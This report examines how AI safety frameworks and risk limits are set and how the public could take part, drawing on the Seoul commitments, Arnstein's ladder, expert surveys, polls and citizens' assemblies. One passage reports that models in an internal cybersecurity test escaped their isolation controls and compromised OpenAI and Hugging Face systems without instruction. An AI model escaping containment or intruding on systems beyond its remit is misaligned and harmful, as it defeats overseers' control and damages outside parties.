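# Public participation in setting AI safety tests and company safety commitments

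## How AI safety standards are set, and where the public could take part

AI safety standards are rules about which dangers a developer must look for in an AI model, how it must test for them, and what it must do when a test goes badly. For the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developers wrote most of the rules themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that tests AI models. People outside companies and governments have had very little say in what these policies contain. Public participation means any arrangement that lets such people inform, shape or make a decision.

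A frontier developer is a company that builds models of this class. Its safety framework is the published document in which it states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment is any promise a developer makes about safety practice, whether voluntary or required by law. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it.

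A risk limit is the most expected harm, or the highest chance of a given harm, that a company or society will accept from an activity. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this a risk tolerance and give an example of a well-specified one: less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million of economic damage per year. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires extra safeguards for a model. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, describes a model that can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read states a risk limit as severity multiplied by probability, though one would expect a company to set that limit first and derive its thresholds from it. Readers therefore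 cannot work out how much risk a given threshold allows.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this sequence, which starts with choosing which risks to track. According to METR, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Meta's framework leaves out self-improvement, Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale. Most of the twelve companies give little or no reason for leaving risks out.

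For each tracked risk, OpenAI's staff write a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group approves it. The risk thresholds are based on this threat model. Safeguards are required before release for a model at the High level and during development for one at the Critical level. The company commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Staff then run the evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its most powerful settings, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

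Outsiders take part mostly in testing, and the company decides whether to include them. OpenAI works with third parties if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask an independent expert for an opinion. Under its framework, Meta brings in outside experts "where appropriate". At G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, four company officers make up the board that oversees frontier models.

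An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had by then promised to commission such reviews. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board of directors, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects. This gives the company less control over who checks its work, but the reviewers are still invited specialists who do not represent the public.

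In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the framework that contained the threshold and introducing monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an awkward finding early, and a rewrite can make rules stricter. Still, one company had chosen which risk to test for, set the threshold, run the test, interpreted the result and begun to revise the framework.

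The breach in Constantin's headline was a separate event that same summer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, running with reduced safeguards, bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The harm reached an outside company during a test, so a public role that begins only when a model is ready for release would have come too late. OpenAI's account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also starts with containment during research and treats internal use as a separate stage.

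Developers can also change their frameworks when they like. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February version moved away from pausing unilaterally. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does include provisions on how to select external reviewers and what access to give them.

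### What companies promised at Seoul

Many of the frameworks exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, and four more joined later. The signatories undertook to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight items. Companies are to assess risks across a model's life (item I), set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III), and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model if they cannot (IV). Items V and VI cover investment in these abilities and internal responsibility for them. Under item VII, companies are to be publicly transparent,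 except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

Only item VIII mentions the public as a possible participant. It asks companies to describe what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks of the models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company adheres to it. Its examples of outsiders are members of the public, academics, civil society groups and governments.

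Item VIII requires companies to explain how they involve outsiders, "if at all", so a company could comply by writing that it involves nobody. The item gives outsiders nothing to invoke if the explanation is poor. Item II, which covers the thresholds themselves, asks for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and leaves the company to decide whom it trusts.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on whether the developer consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it sets its risk tolerance. Eleven scored zero, and Google DeepMind's scored 10% for references to research and to information from industry forums, neither of which is public participation. The scores cover only what is written in the frameworks, so a company might consult people without recording it, though item VIII calls for an explanation. Eight of the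 twenty signatories published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling and colleagues name only six, but they omit IBM and Samsung Electronics, which signed in May 2024 and are not among the twelve that published.

The Seoul text is voluntary. Later steps include the 2026 White House accord, a planned standards body for the industry, and laws in California and the European Union that refer to safety frameworks.

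### Four groups that go by the name of "the public"

Writers on participation differ on who the participants are. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, reviewed the literature and found that policy writers tend to mean citizens, technology designers mean present or future users, and more recent writers on AI mean everyone a system affects. For safety standards, it helps to distinguish four groups, because each has a different claim to take part and a different weakness.

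The general public has a claim to take part because it shares the risks of AI. If someone engineered a pandemic with a model's help, it would reach people who have never used a chatbot. Most members of the public know little about any particular system and have no special stake in it.

People affected by an AI system have a stake in it whether or not they use it. For example, an employer's model may screen out a job applicant. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) argues that participation is meaningful only if people are informed, can consent and have agency, and that this also applies to people who don't use the system directly. A survey of the public is a poor way to hear from affected people because a random sample may include none of them.

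Organised civil society groups, such as charities, campaign groups and professional associations, can employ someone to read a long technical document and can return to the subject the next year. But nobody elected them, and their representatives may differ from the people they speak for. This happened in an American anti-poverty programme of the 1960s, where the residents who joined the planning came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, and their agreement was a poor guide to the views of the unemployed, the young and the very poor.

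Workers include the developer's own employees, who see test results before anyone else, and data workers, whom companies pay to label, rate, moderate or attack-test the material used to train and check AI systems. They know things outsiders don't, but their income depends on the company they might criticise. Anthropic and OpenAI both give employees a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the company's framework, but these channels don't give employees a say in what the framework requires.

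The public could also take part through government, which some would call the proper channel. The foundations OpenAI lists for "democratic governance" are common transparency and accountability rules for developers and stronger public institutions to test models before release. On that view, citizens take part by electing the people who run the institutions. The objection is that a small or poor group can have little influence in a large electorate. Americans had the same argument in the 1960s over whether city councils represented their poorest districts, and it produced the best-known account of what participation is.

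### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein published *Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969, after advising the US housing department on Model Cities, the programme for poor neighbourhoods mentioned above. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, and ranked its forms on eight rungs by how far residents could determine the outcome.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What participants can do |
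|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Govern a programme or institution |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate and share decisions, under rules neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them |
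| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Receive information, usually with no way to answer |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Attend sessions that aim to correct their own attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Sit on a committee that exists to win their support |

Groves and colleagues cite a scheme that matches AI practices to several rungs of the ladder of participation. A model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model and its performance, belongs on the informing rung. A survey of users counts as consultation. A citizen-led board with authority over a dataset and the technologies that developers build from it would be at or near citizen control.

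In practice, most participation sits at the low end of the scale. Groves and colleagues interviewed twelve people in late 2022 and early 2023, nine of them practitioners at commercial AI companies, and concluded that participation at those companies was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. The sample is small and predates most safety frameworks. Later work reaches the same conclusion, though it relies more on earlier literature than on new data. *The Right to AI* (2025) rates users' involvement as informing or consultation at best, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) classes user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism, the middle of the scale. On the same scale, a company that followed item VIII exactly would be informing people.

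Arnstein's cases also suggest what it takes for the public to gain power. In Philadelphia, the residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, the power to delay any plan until the city had settled its differences with the residents, and more than $20,000 a month to pay for its own organisers and planners. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those the residents had demanded it. *Power to the People?* (2022), which traces the history of participation for an AI audience, describes a more common pattern, in which enthusiasm turns to disenchantment and the same people stay in power.

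Arnstein herself said the ladder is a simplification. Real programmes might need 150 rungs, and neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. The ladder also measures only how much power people have, not whether they use it well.

### The case for participation, and the objections

Advocates give three reasons for public participation. The first is legitimacy. People who would be harmed by a catastrophe have a claim to help decide how much risk of it is acceptable, and a company that profits from taking the risk is badly placed to decide for them. The second is better knowledge. For example, planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education, until the residents explained that these shops gave them credit and cashed their cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The third is accountability, since outsiders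 with a recognised role can ask why a company missed or weakened a commitment.

Public participation faces three long-standing objections. The first is that few people have the expertise to judge whether a test of a model's skill in virology is sound, and a confident amateur verdict could do harm. This objection is strong for designing tests but much weaker for choosing a risk limit, which is partly a judgment about values. Secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because details of a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and the Seoul text allows companies to withhold them. The third objection is that participation is expensive and slow, as company staff complained to Groves and colleagues. If a panel had begun work on Anthropic's policy in February 2026 and reported in July, its report would have been four versions out of date.

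## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Setting a risk limit requires an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It also requires a value judgement about how much of that harm is too much, and for whose benefit people should run the risk. Engineers, virologists and security researchers can improve the estimate, but they can't derive the value judgement from it, because two people can agree on every fact about a risk and still disagree about whether to take it.

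### Extending a limit from 50 deaths to 1,000

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, said that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The regulator based this figure on the risk it thought people had tolerated from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary.

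One way to extend this limit to an accident that kills 1,000 people is to hold expected deaths constant. A 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people gives an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 1,000 gives the same average. Another way is to make the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths. Since 1,000 is twenty times 50, the frequency then has to fall by a factor of 400, to 1 in 2 million a year. Both rules have the form F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a, where F is the highest permitted yearly frequency, N is the number of deaths, and a is 1 for the first rule and 2 for the second.

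| Deaths in one accident | Limit with expected deaths constant (a = 1) | Limit falling with the square of deaths (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 200 million a year |

With a = 1, a death counts the same whether the person dies alone or with a thousand others. With a = 2, the number of deaths in each accident is squared, so one disaster that kills 1,000 people is much worse than twenty accidents that kill 50 each. Someone might hold this view because a large disaster can destroy a whole community or overwhelm its hospitals. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites used a = 2, but other authorities have chosen differently.

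Suppose evaluators agree that releasing an AI model would add 1 in 500,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That added risk is well below the first limit but four times the second. More testing might change the estimate, but it could not settle which limit to use.

What the limit covers also matters. The British figure applies to a single site. If each of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments ran one model at exactly 1 in 100,000 a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 1 in 5,000 a year. The British regulator calls that frequency intolerable for an accident a twentieth of the size. Someone therefore has to decide whether to limit the risk from each model or from the whole industry and, if from the whole industry, how to divide the allowed risk between companies.

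Whether the people at risk also benefit is a harder question for AI than for a chemical plant. People who live near a plant may get jobs and local tax revenue in return for the danger. The people who gain most from a frontier model, including the developer's shareholders, may live on a different continent from the people an attack using the model would kill.

### The judgement inside a capability threshold

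A developer that relies on capability thresholds also judges how much risk is acceptable, but without stating the level. When OpenAI set its "High" threshold in biology, it decided that a slightly weaker model is safe enough to release without the extra safeguards, but it doesn't say how much risk that leaves.

More precise thresholds have the same gap. OpenAI sets one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement at the point where a generational improvement in a model takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Stelling and colleagues identify this as one of the few numerical thresholds in any framework. Someone could measure the pace exactly and still not know how much harm OpenAI expects at that speed, or why the threshold is a fifth and not a third. Google DeepMind's framework has become less precise. An earlier version gave a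 doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, and the next version mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates.

Some companies define acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors already pose. A reasonable argument for this approach is that a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But if one company lowers its standards, the others may follow, and total risk can rise without anyone having decided that the total is acceptable.

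Developers have a practical reason to prefer capability thresholds. They can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, while nobody has a reliable way to calculate the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. But even a rough risk limit would be useful, because outsiders could see when a company relaxed it.

### Who sets the limit in nuclear power and aviation

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear power, aviation, shipping and finance among the industries where regulators enforce specific risk limits. Companies usually do the engineering calculations, and a public authority sets the risk limit they have to meet.

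In aviation, American and European regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally among them. The calculation rests on a decision that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. Regulators could have required a tenfold improvement instead, and accident records alone were not enough to decide between the two.

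The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that the average person living near a plant already faces from other accidents. The Commission held workshops and invited public comments before it adopted the goals, but the commissioners made the decision, so the process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

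These industries are an imperfect guide to AI. Aviation regulators could start from millions of hours of flight, while no comparable record exists for attacks carried out with a frontier model's help. That makes the risk harder to estimate, but it doesn't justify letting the company that profits from a risk decide how much of it is acceptable. Frontier AI developers still make that decision, although a UK committee has called on the government to define acceptable risk.

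### How developers' frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 100% that it could hardly do better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

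Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, or risk limit. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Anthropic, the overall leader, scored 7%. NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere each scored 3%.

The companies with higher scores had mostly described the harms they want to prevent. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI's framework refers to misuse that causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Under OpenAI's framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, more than a hundred times xAI's figure. Neither OpenAI nor xAI says what probability of such a harm it would accept, so nobody could place either in the table above.

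To get full marks on public consultation, a framework needs a structured process for seeking public input on the risk tolerance and conditions under which the company must get input from regulators. Every company except Google DeepMind scored zero on this criterion, which makes up a tenth of the risk tolerance section and less than 1% of the overall score.

The study's ranking of companies has weaknesses. The criteria come from a framework that SaferAI researchers helped to write, and SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which ranked third. The difference between a score of 25% and one of 50% is partly a matter of opinion. These problems hardly affect the finding on consultation, because the documents contained almost nothing on it to score. Even a company that adopted the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 23% on setting a risk tolerance, though it would reach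 75% on governance.

Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy. When Stelling and colleagues revised their text in 2026, they mentioned the version Anthropic released that February but didn't score it.

### What experts think about who should decide

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people they invited, 268 belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers from outside the network. In all, 166 people took part, though many skipped questions. The table gives the average ratings for statements on who should set thresholds and who should contribute.

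| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations should give input | 1.28 |
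| Intergovernmental organisations should give input | 1.19 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

Of the survey's 98 statements, experts gave the lowest rating to the one saying that companies alone should set thresholds, which is close to the current arrangement. They gave the second-highest rating (1.54) to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and they largely agreed that companies may play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

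The experts surveyed were less enthusiastic about input from the public than from any other group, including the companies. Some warned that the public and affected people often lack the technical knowledge to give useful input. But the survey used "threshold" for several things, including risk limits, capability thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training. Technical knowledge matters far more for some of these than for others, and the question about public input didn't distinguish between them. An expert who wanted the public to choose the risk limit but not to weigh in on technical subjects such as virology might well have given a lukewarm answer.

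Participants had no favourite method for choosing a risk limit. They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but also tended to agree that limits from other industries may not suit AI (0.82). They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring a limit from the risks people accept in everyday life, for example by driving. The average response was zero on whether a company should be barred from deploying any system that exceeds a risk limit, mainly because participants distrusted the methods for estimating risk.

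Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of those who completed the survey, were less keen to tie capability thresholds to risk limits. They rated the idea at −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The group is small, but the gap matters because this step would force developers to state how much risk their thresholds allow.

The survey recorded the views of invited experts at one point in time. Nearly two-thirds of them were men, and almost half were in the United States or Britain. The researchers also ran a public consultation on an OECD website, which they advertised by email and on LinkedIn. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. Eight people stressed the need for public consultation, and twelve stressed the need for expert assessment. Anyone can respond to a consultation like this, but the people who hear about it and answer are mostly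 those who already follow the subject.

### What the polls asked

Opinion polls reach a much wider group, and American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in autumn 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in AI company leaders. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

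Other polls had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, and 12% wanted less. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the same poll found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI.

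The polls agree closely enough that it is hard to argue Americans are content to leave safety to the companies. It is less clear whom Americans would put in charge. Navigator Research found that people most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey for a Harvard research centre in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Both results can be true, since a person may approve of an agency and still trust outside experts more, but an advocate could cite either one alone as what the public wants.

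None of these questions measures what risk limit people would accept. Someone who supports independent safety standards would give the pollster the same answer whether they wanted to limit the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 2 million. The Quinnipiac question mentions slower development as a drawback, but doesn't specify whether the delay would last a month or ten years, or which medical advances it would postpone. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but that doesn't show how likely they think it is, since a person can be very concerned about a 1% chance. Votes don't necessarily specify a risk limit either. The day before, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but a candidate can promise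 those without naming any level of risk.

Polls are more useful for deciding which dangers to look at than for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Quinnipiac found that 52% worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. A developer could consider this when choosing which risks to track, but it would be foolish to drop a danger because fewer people worry about it.

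### Lay judgement and expert authority

There are good reasons to distrust the answers to a poll that asks people directly for a risk limit. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans to estimate yearly deaths from dozens of causes. People overestimated rare and dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated common ones, such as diabetes. Very small probabilities are also hard to tell apart. Hammitt and Graham (1999), in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection*, found that the amount people say they would pay to reduce a risk varies far too little with the size of the reduction. Respondents might therefore give much the same answer about 1 in 100,000 as about 1 in 2 million.

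Some apparent errors are differences in values. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had several groups rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while risk specialists put it twentieth. Yet these two groups also estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths in an average year. They ranked it first because of what might happen in a bad year, much as someone who preferred the squared rule in the worked example would. Their factual beliefs also mattered, since many of them expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year.

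Experts have no special authority over the value judgments in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A virologist knows better than a bus driver how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen, but has no better claim to say whether one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than twenty that kill 50 each. Schuett's experts couldn't agree on how to choose a risk limit, and many experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them. The same reasoning limits what any one public may decide. An American majority has no obvious right to accept the risk of a pandemic on behalf of people in other countries.

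The evidence on lay judgement is therefore an argument against asking people to estimate probabilities, and against basing a risk limit on a quick poll. It is a much weaker argument against letting people choose between clearly explained limits. Specialists could estimate the risks and express them in a form people can grasp. For example, an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 2,000 over fifty years, and an annual risk of 1 in 2 million is about 1 in 40,000 over the same period. People would also need time and evidence, which citizens' assemblies try to provide.

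This division of labour is imperfect, because whoever prepares the options can influence the choice. The estimates will also be very uncertain. If specialists think the yearly chance of an attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, someone has to decide whether to act on the middle of that range or the high end. That decision isn't just technical, because it depends on how much people are willing to give up to avoid a disaster that may never come.

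## Citizens' assemblies and public consultations on AI rules

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror a population. Members hear evidence and discuss it, usually over several weekends, then make recommendations. More than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes have taken place worldwide, according to *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), a paper from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. AI companies have mostly chosen cheaper forms of consultation that involve more people but take less of each person's time.

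### From the question to the response

Suppose a government wants an assembly to set a limit on the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. If it asked "How safe should AI be?", nobody could apply the answer. A choice between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2 million would give a usable answer, but members who wanted a different limit couldn't propose it. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which began in 2019, had a question between these extremes. The government asked 150 people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The members could decide how to reach the target, but not the target itself. If a developer set its own risk limit and asked an assembly only how to meet it, the members would have no say in the main value judgement.

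Organisers then invite thousands of people at random and draw lots among those who accept to form a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. If 100 members were a simple random sample, the share who held a view would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the population's share. (For an evenly divided population, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 9.8 points.) A 55–45 vote in an assembly of that size is therefore weak evidence of what most people would decide. With 1,000 members, the margin would be about 3 points.

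A larger problem is that most people turn the invitation down. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what to do about online adverts that used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Thousands volunteered, and the organisers chose 447 of them, according to Audrey Tang, then digital minister. Even 10,000 volunteers would have been only 5% of the people invited.

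People who volunteer for an assembly may differ from the rest of the population in their opinions on its topic. Say half the population wants the stricter risk limit, and 4% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 2% of the rest. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then want the stricter limit. That 17-point error is larger than the sampling error, and adding members doesn't reduce it. Quotas for age or region help only if those traits are correlated with the opinion. Climate Assembly UK, which invited 30,000 households and met in 2020, therefore added a quota for how concerned people were about climate change. An assembly on AI could set a similar quota based on a question from a national poll.

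Lotteries can also miss small groups entirely. If an AI system has harmed 2% of the population, there is a 13% chance that an assembly of 100 will include none of them. Organisers who want to hear from these people have to invite them separately, as witnesses or as extra members.

Specialists then brief the members, who can question them and ask to hear from others. Whoever picks the specialists has a lot of influence, and many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for developers. A common safeguard is an advisory board of people who disagree with one another, which must approve the briefing material before members see it.

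Members deliberate mostly in small groups with a facilitator. In Taiwan they met online at 44 tables of about ten. Tang describes software that showed transcripts, encouraged quiet people to speak and cut off interruptions after five seconds. Only proposals that everyone at a table could accept went forward. This rule keeps a narrow majority from overriding everyone else, but it can also block proposals with broad support. If one person in ten flatly rejects a strict risk limit and nobody changes their mind, about two-thirds of tables of ten will have at least one objector, and the limit will fail there.

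The assembly then votes, and organisers often require a large majority to pass a recommendation. In Taiwan, according to Tang, more than 85% of members were happy with the final package, and the rest said they could live with it. The government regulated the adverts by law within months. Tang, citing official sources, adds that scams of this kind fell by more than 94% in 2025. But Tang was the minister in charge during the assembly, and the figure doesn't separate this law's effect from that of other anti-fraud measures.

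Recommendations bind nobody unless someone with authority has promised to act on them. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members met again and gave the government's treatment of their work an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. By contrast, when Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion in wider circumstances, the government put a constitutional change to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved it.

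In all three countries, a government convened the assembly and could change the law afterwards. A company that convenes one can make a weaker version of the same promise by stating in advance which decisions the result will settle, setting a date for its reply, and agreeing to publish its reasons if it rejects a recommendation.

### Scoring agreement between divided groups

DemocracyNext's *New Paper*, which announced the 2026 study, concedes that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale. Online opinion mapping is a cheaper method. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. Software then sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. The best-known program for this is Polis, which is open source.

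Polis also gives each statement a group-aware consensus score, which is high only if every group tends to agree with the statement. For each group, the program adds 1 to the number of people who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first figure by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups together:

score = product, over all groups, of (agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

Adding 1 to a group's agree votes and 2 to its total votes keeps a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and agreed with it, the group's estimated agreement is 2/3 rather than 100%.

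Take one group of 300 people and another of 100, all of whom vote on two statements.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, in the group of 300 | 270 | 195 |
| Agree, in the group of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Share of all 400 votes | 72.5% | 64% |
| Estimated agreement in each group | 0.90 and 0.21 | 0.65 and 0.60 |
| Group-aware consensus score | 0.18 | 0.39 |

A wins an ordinary vote, while B wins on consensus because most people in both groups accept it. The smaller group influences the consensus score as much as the larger one, although it is a third of the size. This protects minorities, but it also lets a minority that dislikes safety rules block nearly all of them.

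The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 85% of each group supports a statement, it scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.52 with four. A high score shows only that people who disagree on other things agree on the statement. They may disagree on the risk limit, and the method would then leave it out.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a set of written principles called a constitution. In the original method, one model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and those choices become training data. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public input on technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to write a different set, as Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes.

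*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the full method. A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. The non-profit CIP calls them a representative group in its own account, but the researchers had screened out anyone who hadn't recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without the screen, people had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. The screen solved that problem by excluding the people who knew least about AI, whereas a citizens' assembly would have briefed them.

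Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Polis found two opinion groups.

The researchers then had to decide how much consensus a statement needed. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the public statements in order, from the highest score down, until they also had 95. The lowest score included was 0.723. With two groups, that takes about 85% agreement in each, and statement B in the example above would have fallen far short. The researchers chose this length because they knew the training method worked with it, but this made the consensus required for a public rule depend on how much Anthropic's staff had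 happened to write.

About half of the concepts and values in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on balanced information and on the needs of people with disabilities. It left out two statements that the groups disagreed on, one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

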